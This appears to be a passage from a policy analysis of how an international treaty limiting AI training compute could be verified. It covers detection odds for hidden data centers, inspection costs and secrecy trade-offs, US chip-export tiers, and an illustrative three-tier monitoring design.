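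The time available for detection is the breakout time minus the time governments need to respond. Suppose they need 90 days to confirm a violation and act on it. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 292 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so governments would have to detect it within the first 202. If the measures have a 50% chance of detecting the site within a year, and the daily chance is constant while it remains hidden, the chance of detecting it soon enough is only about 32%. That chance is higher if analysts notice the construction before the chips arrive. Daley likewise says that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

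A moderate chance of detection might still be enough to deter cheating. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026), Naci Cankaya argues that monitored states want to keep any cheating secret, so deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the loss a state would suffer if caught. If that product has to exceed the gain from cheating, a 55% chance of detection deters a state that would lose more than about 1.8 times what it could gain. With a 10% chance, the loss would have to be more than ten times the gain.

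For AI, both the punishment for cheating and the gain from it are uncertain. Ifft thinks the response to violations was probably the weakest part of past verification systems, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. A cheating state might therefore reasonably expect to escape serious punishment. If a government believed that a few months' lead in AI would give it a lasting advantage over everyone else, even a 90% chance of detection might not deter it. Daley thinks limited monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last.

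A treaty could state its standard in terms that experts can test. For example, it might require a 90% chance of detecting any undeclared site capable of a prohibited run, at least 90 days before the run could finish. Today's methods almost certainly couldn't meet that standard for a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, so negotiators would have to choose between a higher training limit, a lower probability and a longer search before the treaty took effect.

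Daley recommends joint testing before governments commit to such numbers. Teams from both sides would agree in advance what kind of cheating to simulate, have independent groups repeat the tests, and publish uncertainty ranges, while keeping sensitive methods secret. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection each time a deal came close. Scientists did similar work for the later treaty that banned all nuclear tests, developing and trying out parts of its monitoring system before governments agreed on the text. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks an AI version would need much shorter cycles.

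## What do the steps cost in secrets, staff and money?

The biggest drawback of verification is probably that it exposes secrets; money matters much less. Keeping two inspectors on duty at each of 100 large data centers might take 1,000 people and cost €490 million a year, which is less than 1% of the value the chips there lose each year. Recruiting people who understand AI may be harder than finding the money, since companies pay them several times what international inspectors earn.

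### Too little access or too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an arms control deal must give the monitoring state enough access to detect cheating, while assuring the monitored state that this access won't leave it much weaker in a conflict. Inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If no level of access satisfies both states, they can't make a deal, even if both would gain from one.

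Suppose one state will sign a compute treaty only if it has at least a 60% chance of detecting a violation. Its rival will sign only if leaked secrets cost it no more than 10% of what the treaty is worth to it. With these invented figures, only the last option satisfies both:

| Access | Chance of detection | Cost of leaked secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at the gate | 30% | 2% |
| Inspectors inside the building | 50% | 8% |
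| Inspectors who can read the code | 90% | 40% |
| Inspectors inside, plus a sensor that reports only violations | 70% | 9% |

Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three historical periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had no weapons programs to hide, but its obstruction kept other governments from believing that. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

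Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never produces false alarms. AI monitoring would produce them, and each one could lead to a visit that exposed more secrets. The trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets could therefore be worse for compute than in the model.

### What each step exposes

| Step | What a rival could learn | One way to limit it |
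|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Site locations, total capacity, main customers | Give the register only to the verifying body |
| Remote sensing | Construction schedules, power and cooling | Agree on who receives the images |
| Periodic inspections | Building layout, chip types, network connections | Cover equipment that inspectors don't need to see |
| Resident inspectors | Breakdowns, deliveries, names and habits of staff | Fixed routes and escorts |
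| Hardware-based monitoring | Timing of training runs and, in some designs, model weights, training methods and customer data | Release only the result of each check |

A complete register of where AI chips are would also be a list of targets. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that armed forces that depend on AI chips won't want a rival to know where all those chips are. It suggests research into data centers in shipping containers. Inspectors could check a container, and the owner could then move it to a secret location while monitoring equipment inside continued to report on the chips. Secret locations would conflict with a register of addresses, so a treaty would need a special rule for military chips. It would also need a way to stop the owner from connecting a hundred containers into one large cluster.

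If a state's rivals already have satellite images of its sites, using such images for verification reveals little more to them. But if the verifying body shares the images with every member, smaller neighbors may see a site in detail for the first time.

Inspectors may learn less than governments fear. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that someone walking through a data center would see mainly the layout, hardware and connections they came to check. It recommends keeping AI chips away from military equipment so that inspecting the chips doesn't expose the equipment. The argument is weaker for inspectors stationed on site, who might notice over several months which chips keep failing or which engineers are unhappy enough to recruit as spies. The argument doesn't apply to inspectors who read training code.

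### Better analysis reveals more

Better analysis should make it possible to detect more violations with less data, but Daley points out that it can also extract more secrets from that data. For example, a series of reports on total chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store the data and reanalyze it years later with better AI.

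Daley thinks this could start a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences will share less, so its rival will be less sure that it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, which makes the state more worried about spying. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Reporting less detail could weaken the loop. If a site reports its weekly computing total on a scale of 1,000 levels, each report carries up to about 10 bits of information, or 130 bits over a 13-week quarter. A single quarterly yes-or-no answer about whether any run had exceeded the limit would carry at most one bit, but it could arrive after a 29-day run had ended. Daily answers would come sooner, and a long series of "no" answers would still reveal almost nothing. The verifying body would need equipment that could produce these answers reliably without passing on the underlying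 data.

### Equipment that reveals less

Under *managed access*, inspectors can enter a sensitive site, but the host can restrict where they go and what they see. In nuclear inspections, the host may cover an object and let inspectors weigh it or measure its outside. At a data center, the host could turn off screens and cover unrelated equipment, and inspectors could choose which racks to open. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that negotiators would still have to work out equivalent measures for AI hardware.

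Managed access can't hide a training method from someone who has to check it. To keep the method secret during such a check, *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral data center that rival states would build and guard together. An operator would send its encrypted data there. Computers would check the data against hashes the operator had already published and test whether the work had followed the rules. Both sides would see the result without the verifying state seeing the operator's data or the operator seeing the verifier's secret tests.

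The monitored state also has to trust the monitoring equipment, since a network tap could contain a hidden transmitter. Simple devices are easier to trust because they don't need the most advanced chips, so the two sides could make them together at an older factory. The monitored state could also take some of the devices apart. If the verifier supplied 200 taps and had tampered with 20, dismantling 22 at random would give about a 90% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with.

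*Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that states could design, build and install narrow-purpose devices outside the chips in perhaps several months of focused work, and that full verification of data centers would take a few years of serious effort. The shorter estimate looks optimistic, because the report also says that many questions about the cost and difficulty of recording network traffic at scale are still open.

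*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious about hardware, because engineers still have to design or identify suitable taps and sensors, build tamper-proof server enclosures, and set up small clusters that both sides can physically secure. They also need tests for code and data that an operator has designed to defeat a rerun. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need much less preparation, but they can expose employees to pressure from both governments.

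The paper also warns that verification could concentrate information and power. For example, a device that can switch chips off would let whoever controlled it commit sabotage. The paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Daley calls the general goal *filterability*. A filterable system separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what information left the site. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but thinks it's unproven that a whole system could do this against a hostile government. Zero-knowledge proofs can limit what one exchange reveals, but can't stop an intelligence agency from combining the result with other sources.

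Nobody seems to have measured how much information each step would leak in practice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 verification mechanisms by weighing their effectiveness against privacy concerns, the research they need and the difficulty of introducing them, but its assessment is informal.

### How many inspectors?

The existing inspectorates are small. The IAEA has about 350 inspectors (heise online, *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*) and the OPCW has roughly 100 (Andersson Sundén and colleagues). The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Andersson Sundén and colleagues). Its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023 (Nuclear Engineering International), or about 40 days each. Inspectors spend the rest of the year on other work, such as preparation, travel, training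 and analysis.

Resident inspectors would spend more of their time on site, but someone has to be there at night and on weekends. Suppose each works 220 eight-hour days a year. The number needed to keep one person on duty at all times is:

(24 × 365) ÷ (220 × 8) ≈ 5

Keeping two people on duty therefore requires a team of ten. The table compares monthly visits to 500 smaller sites with a team of this size at each of 100 large sites, about as many as Epoch AI's catalog lists. The cost column is based on the IAEA's 2026 verification budget of €171.4 million, or about €490,000 per inspector, which also covers laboratories, equipment and office staff.

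| Arrangement | Inspectors | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits to 500 sites, two inspectors for one day each | 300 | €150 million |
| Two residents always on duty at 100 sites | 1,000 | €490 million |
| Teams of 30 at 100 sites, the maximum under the INF Treaty | 3,000 | €1.5 billion |

Even the smaller resident force would be nearly three times the size of the IAEA's inspectorate. Two people on duty also can't compare cables in one hall while searching bags at the gate. Cameras and sensors could do some of this work, but someone would have to investigate their alarms.

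The first inspection of each site would need extra staff. *Verification for International AI Governance* says repeatedly checking every chip is impractical. It recommends one full inspection at the start, followed by random checks and visits to equipment the operator has repaired or replaced.

Pay could also be a problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' salaries at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI. Most residents wouldn't need that expertise, since a good technician can check seals and serial numbers. But if one in ten of the 1,000 residents were a senior AI engineer, paying them market rates instead of inspectors' salaries would add about $37 million to $290 million a year.

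If an agency couldn't pay those salaries, its best inspectors might leave for the companies they had inspected and take what they knew about competitors with them. A long ban on such moves would protect secrets but make recruitment even harder. The OPCW limits employment to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses expertise as a result.

### Flat budgets and late payments

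A verifying body funded by member states might struggle to keep up with the growth of compute. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates 39% of the operating budget to nuclear verification. The total has not risen since 2025, even for inflation, although the agency is safeguarding a record amount of nuclear material. If a compute agency's budget stayed flat while the world's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, its spending per H100-equivalent would fall by more than 90% in two years.

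Chemical weapons inspectors have similar limits. The OPCW (2025) set aside €33.2 million for verification from its 2026 budget of €82.9 million. It plans 210 industry inspections that year, compared with 241 per year before the COVID-19 pandemic. The Indian delegation urged it to return to 241 in 2027 (*Agenda Item 13*, 2025).

Members may also pay late. The EU expressed strong concern that €124.2 million of the IAEA's regular contributions for 2025, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid. The regular budget covers inspections but not all of the new technology they need. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) says that major improvements increasingly depend on voluntary contributions from member states and other partners. A compute agency would need new equipment more often than the IAEA does, because each generation of chips may draw power or send data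 differently.

Governments could pay for some of the development before there is a treaty. The think tank IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would help lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology, set up hardware for testing it and coordinate building a fully verifiable data center. The $84 million is for the whole center, so it doesn't show what verification alone would cost.

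A fee on each chip would bring in more money as the agency's workload grew. Spread over today's 44 million H100-equivalents, €490 million a year comes to about €11 each. Owners could pay several years in advance when they registered a new chip, which would reduce the risk of late payments. If states paid the fee instead, the United States, with about 72% of the world's AI compute, would owe roughly €350 million a year and could cripple the agency by withholding it.

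### Who bears the burden?

When a foreign company owns a data center, the host government and the company bear different burdens. The host has to admit the inspectors, protect them and pass the necessary laws. The company and its customers risk losing their secrets, while most of the profit may go abroad. The host might therefore agree to more access than the company's home government would like. A treaty could have both governments approve the inspection procedures in advance, without giving either a veto over individual visits. It could also charge the owner for inspections, so that the host doesn't pay for a tier it reached because of chips that belong to others.

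Stricter duties for large holders seem financially fair. A resident team of ten costs about €5 million a year whether the site has 1,000 H100s or 100,000. That is almost as much as the chips lose in value each year at the smaller site, but less than 1% of the annual loss at the larger one. Large holders also have shorter breakout times, so other countries have more reason to want inspectors at their sites.

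The loss of secrecy is harder to share fairly. The states with the most compute would have to reveal the most, and they probably have the most valuable models and training methods. Their companies could also lose business to competitors in lightly inspected countries if customers worried about who might see their data. Inspecting large sites the same way in every country would reduce those competitors' advantage. The United States and China would probably accept such exposure only if each learned as much about the other as it revealed.

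Small holders complain instead that a country just starting to build data centers would face inspection costs as it grew, while the established powers built theirs before the rules existed. Funding inspections through a worldwide chip fee would ease this problem, because most of the money would come from the countries that already have the most chips.

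## How many tiers are workable?

Three or four tiers are probably workable. If measurement error were the only limit, six might be possible, but the five steps don't divide into six different sets of duties, and few states have enough compute to qualify for the highest tiers. The closest real attempts, two sets of US chip-export rules, each had three levels. The US government dropped both before enforcing them.

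### What limits the number

Suppose estimates of a state's compute can be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. A state with 10,000 H100-equivalents could then appear to have anything from 5,000 to 20,000, a fourfold range. If tier boundaries were closer together than that, two of them could fall inside the range, and the estimate could put the state in any of three tiers. Boundaries should therefore be at least a factor of 4 apart or, in general, the square of the error factor. The table illustrates this rule for boundaries between 1,000 and 1,000,000 H100-equivalents.

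| Possible error, either way | Minimum spacing | Most boundaries | Most tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 2.25 times | 9 | 10 |
| Factor of 2 | 4 times | 5 | 6 |
| Factor of 5 | 25 times | 3 | 4 |
| Factor of 10 | 100 times | 2 | 3 |

The first row matches the uncertainty in most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, but an estimate for a single country could be much less certain. In Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, 3.36 million units have small or unknown owners. If 80,000 of those were in a country that had declared 20,000 other units, its real total would be five times its declared one.

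Even at the minimum spacing, many states' tiers would be in doubt. With a factor-of-2 error, any state between half and twice a boundary could be placed on the wrong side of it. If boundaries are 4 times apart, these zones meet, so practically every state between the lowest and highest boundaries could belong to either of two tiers. If states are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, spacing the boundaries 10 times apart reduces the share in doubt to 60%, and spacing them 100 times apart reduces it to 30%. Six tiers is therefore the upper limit, and the parties to a treaty with that many would spend much of their time on appeals.

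Each tier also needs noticeably different duties from the next. Satellites can watch every country without permission, so remote sensing doesn't define a tier. Resident inspectors and hardware monitors mostly belong together, because the inspectors can't see workloads and the monitors need guarding. That leaves roughly three packages: declarations with an occasional visit, regular inspections, and continuous monitoring. A treaty could split regular inspections into two tiers by frequency, but going from two random visits a year to four raises the chance of catching a 29-day run only from 15% to 27%.

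Inspectors' limited time is another reason to use the heavier packages in fewer places. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using automatic location checks first, video to corroborate them, and physical inspections for high-risk exports or unexplained anomalies. They doubt that even the $450 million requested for the American export-control agency in 2027 would fully close its resource gap.

The last limit on the number of tiers is the number of states. By the earlier estimate, all countries except the United States and China share about 8 million H100-equivalents, so at most eight of them can have a million each, and at most 80 can have 100,000 each. The real numbers must be lower, since some countries have far more than these minimums. A tier with only two members can still be worthwhile if they have dozens of very large sites.

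### American chip-export tiers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that Avellar and Grunewald discuss, has worked on three schemes in two years for controlling access to American AI chips. BIS had to choose units and boundaries for these schemes, as the designers of a treaty's tiers would. The schemes mostly determine who can get chips, though, while the tiers would determine how closely inspectors check them.

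The first scheme was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it put the United States and 18 allies in Tier 1, and Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, in Tier 3. Everyone else was in Tier 2. A country's tier depended on its relationship with the United States. Compute mattered only within Tier 2, where each country had an allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that officials would normally approve exports up to the allocation and refuse them beyond it. A government could double its allocation by giving the United States certain assurances.

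Small orders didn't count toward the allocation. Under a separate exception, any buyer outside Tier 3 could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Thirty buyers in one country could therefore have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than the country's whole allocation, without using any of it. However, the rule required each buyer to certify that it was within the yearly limit, and it excluded sales through distributors.

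Large buyers had an incentive to accept more oversight. A company in a Tier 2 country could apply for "validated" status, which required it to meet security standards and submit to reporting and auditing. In return, according to White House figures in SiliconANGLE (2025), it could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years.

Nobody found out how countries would behave near these limits. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements took effect, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it only on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that it was never enforced.

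The second scheme graded purchases instead of countries. In March 2026, Reuters journalists Alper and Nellis reported on a document in which officials considered asking foreign governments for investment or security guarantees before approving exports of 200,000 chips or more. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, and Tom's Hardware describe three levels, measured in NVIDIA's GB300 chips:

| Size | Reported treatment |
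|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | Simplified review, with possible exemptions |
| Larger installations | Approval before applying for a license, disclosure of business activities, possible on-site inspections by US officials |
| More than 200,000 owned by one company in one country | The host government joins the approval process, makes security commitments and invests in American AI infrastructure |

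This draft seems to be the closest any government has come to a ladder, because scrutiny would have increased with the amount of compute and the middle level would have included inspections. Its two boundaries were a factor of 200 apart, so by the square rule it could have tolerated chip counts that were off by a factor of 14. But such wide spacing would have put purchases of 2,000 and 150,000 chips at the same level. Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason, as Freifeld (2026) reported. An official later called the discussions preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

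The third scheme is in force but has almost no tiers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19, exporters need a license if they know that the chips are for a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS selected for their smuggling risk. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The commerce secretary has wide discretion over which buyers face more safeguards (Wang, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, 2026), a power that a treaty could hardly give to one member's minister.

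### Trouble at the boundaries

When duties begin at a fixed size, companies try to stay below it. Many French labor regulations apply from 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) shows a cluster of firms just under that number and a sharp drop at it. Similarly, NVIDIA designed its H20 chip to fit under American export limits.

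A state might likewise stop at 99,000 H100-equivalents if heavier checks began at 100,000. Its breakout time for a run of 10^26 FLOP would be only about half a day longer than that of a state with 101,000. If it stops there, the boundary acts as a voluntary cap, which other governments may welcome. The boundary causes problems if the state keeps buying chips without registering them, or if its companies build their next data center in another country.

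Companies can also split their capacity. The November rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves customers from restricted countries. That may be lawful, but it shows how quickly a threshold can affect the way companies arrange their compute. A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies, apparently without any of them reaching the threshold. Ansari warns about splitting across providers and cites a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold. The warnings would still miss customers who divided their work among providers, unless the providers pooled their records.

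Estimation errors could also move states repeatedly between tiers. If a state has exactly 100,000 H100-equivalents, the boundary between two tiers, and each yearly estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, it would change tiers every second year on average, even if its stock of chips stayed the same. Inspectors would have to set up offices and then close them again.

### Testing the remedies

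Separate entry and exit levels deal with this last problem well. Suppose a state enters a tier when its estimate reaches 100,000, and estimates can be off by a factor of 1.5. Its true total could be as low as 67,000, and a later estimate of the same stock could be as low as 44,000. If the exit level is 44,000, measurement error alone cannot move the state back down. If estimates could be off by a factor of 2, the exit level would have to be 25,000. In a six-tier system, that is the entry level of the tier below, so separate levels work much better when there are few tiers.

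Rolling averages also smooth out errors, but they lag well behind compute because it grows so fast. If a state's compute doubles every year, a three-year average is only 58% of the current figure and crosses a tier boundary about nine months late. At the world's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the average is 46% of the current figure and crosses nearly eight months late. A treaty could use an average to decide when to move a state down a tier and the latest figure to decide when to move it up.

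Advance notice of construction gives inspectors time to prepare, though not for sites that a state intends to hide. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, some validated companies had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data center. In that time, a state whose compute grows 3.3-fold a year would add about 80%, going from 60,000 H100-equivalents to about 108,000, for example. Recruitment and talks about access could start when notice is given, while the tier would change only when the chips arrived.

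Random inspections in every tier reduce the reward for staying just below a boundary, because sites below it can still be inspected. They also make it riskier to split a prohibited operation among small sites. If each site has an independent 10% chance of a visit in a given year, a company using ten sites has a 65% chance that inspectors will visit at least one.

None of these remedies gives a state a reason to want a higher tier. The validated status in the AI Diffusion Rule gave companies such a reason, because those that accepted more oversight could buy more chips. A treaty could offer faster approval of chip imports to states that accept heavier checks. This would appeal to countries that depend on foreign chips, though probably not to the United States, which designs most AI chips.

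### Tiers or a formula?

With three tiers, negotiators would need to agree on two boundaries and three sets of procedures, and any minister could understand what the country had signed. Fewer states would be near a boundary, because the boundaries would be far apart. But duties would increase sharply at each boundary, which would tempt states to stay below it.

More tiers would mean a smaller increase in monitoring at each boundary. If crossing a boundary meant only two or three extra visits a year, few governments would bother to avoid it. But a state whose compute grew 3.3-fold a year would cross a boundary every 14 months if boundaries were a factor of 4 apart, rather than every 23 months if they were a factor of 10 apart. Each crossing would bring new procedures and possibly a new dispute over the count.

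A continuous formula has no boundaries to avoid. One natural version would keep the same chance of catching a prohibited run at every size. If visits come at random, the earlier formula for detection probability gives:

visits a year = −ln(1 − detection probability) ÷ breakout time in years

For a 90% chance of a visit during a run of 10^26 FLOP, with all the chips at one site, the results are:

| H100-equivalents | Breakout time | Visits a year |
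|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 292 days | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 288 |

A system without tiers could use a rule that, unlike the IAEA's square-root ceiling, makes the number of visits proportional to compute. Miscounting compute by a factor of 2 would then double or halve the visits, but it could not put a state under a different regime. However, each additional chip would bring slightly more inspection, so every state would have a small reason to understate its total. With tiers, that reason is mostly limited to states near a boundary.

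The bigger limitation is that a formula can only adjust duties that come in amounts, such as visits, sample sizes and fees. It can't adjust permissions that are either granted or not, such as reading the training code or installing a network tap. In the last row of the table, inspectors visit on most days of the year, so they might as well be stationed on site permanently. A sensible system would use tiers to set what kind of access inspectors have and a formula to set how often they use it.

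### A three-tier design

This illustrative design assumes a treaty that prohibits training runs above 10^26 FLOP. In every tier, states would keep a register of their chips, accept a permanent right of access, and give 180 days' notice before installing chips at a new site planned for more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Sites without resident inspectors would get random visits at the same rate in every country, about three a year for each 10,000 H100-equivalents they held. A site with 2,000 would get a visit roughly every 20 months.

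| | Lower tier | Middle tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents in the state | Below 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Above 100,000, or any cluster above 50,000 |
| Register | Yearly | Every 90 days | Every 30 days |
| Evidence between visits | Transfer notices | Chip location checks, and tamper-proof work records once they are ready | The same, plus resident inspectors and hardware monitoring at clusters above 50,000 |
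| Search for undeclared sites | Satellites and tips | Random visits to some large electricity users | More such visits, and checks for hidden links between sites |

A state would leave a tier only after two yearly counts below 44% of the entry level. Staffing the visits would be manageable. Even if all 8 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China were at sites without resident inspectors, three visits per 10,000 would come to 2,400 a year. If each visit took two inspectors one day, and each inspector spent 40 days a year in the field, that would require 120 inspectors.

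Suppose a middle-tier state begins the year with 60,000 H100-equivalents, divided between two sites, and steadily doubles to 120,000 by filling a new campus, which it announced the previous July, 180 days before the first chips arrived. In late September its total passes 100,000 and it enters the upper tier. The campus passes 50,000 in mid-November and gets a resident team of ten, whom the verifying body has had 16 months since the announcement to recruit. If the verifying body had relied on a yearly count, it would have noticed the change of tier in January, more than three months late, which is long enough for three prohibited runs.

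If the state stopped at 99,000 chips and its companies put the other 21,000 in a neighboring country that had few, the state would avoid resident inspectors. But the neighbor would enter the middle tier, and the new site would get about six visits a year. The state might instead install all 60,000 chips at the campus and register only 35,000. About 42% of the installed chips would then be missing from the register, and an inspector who checked five at random would have a 93% chance of finding at least one unregistered chip. A secret fourth site would be much harder to detect, and changing the number of tiers wouldn't help.

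The design works less well when algorithms improve. The state's breakout time falls from 49 days to 24 during the year because the state doubles its chips. If training a model of the same ability also needs only a third of the operations by December, the time falls to about eight days. A treaty that lowered its boundaries to match would start the next year with an upper tier at 33,000 H100-equivalents and resident inspectors at clusters above about 17,000. The state's two older sites would then need resident teams too, for a total of 30 inspectors.

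After a second cut, the upper tier would begin at about 11,000, close to the smallest site that satellite analysts can reliably find. Satellites could then do little to check the registers of middle-tier states, so inspectors there would depend far more on chip tracking, tips and random visits.
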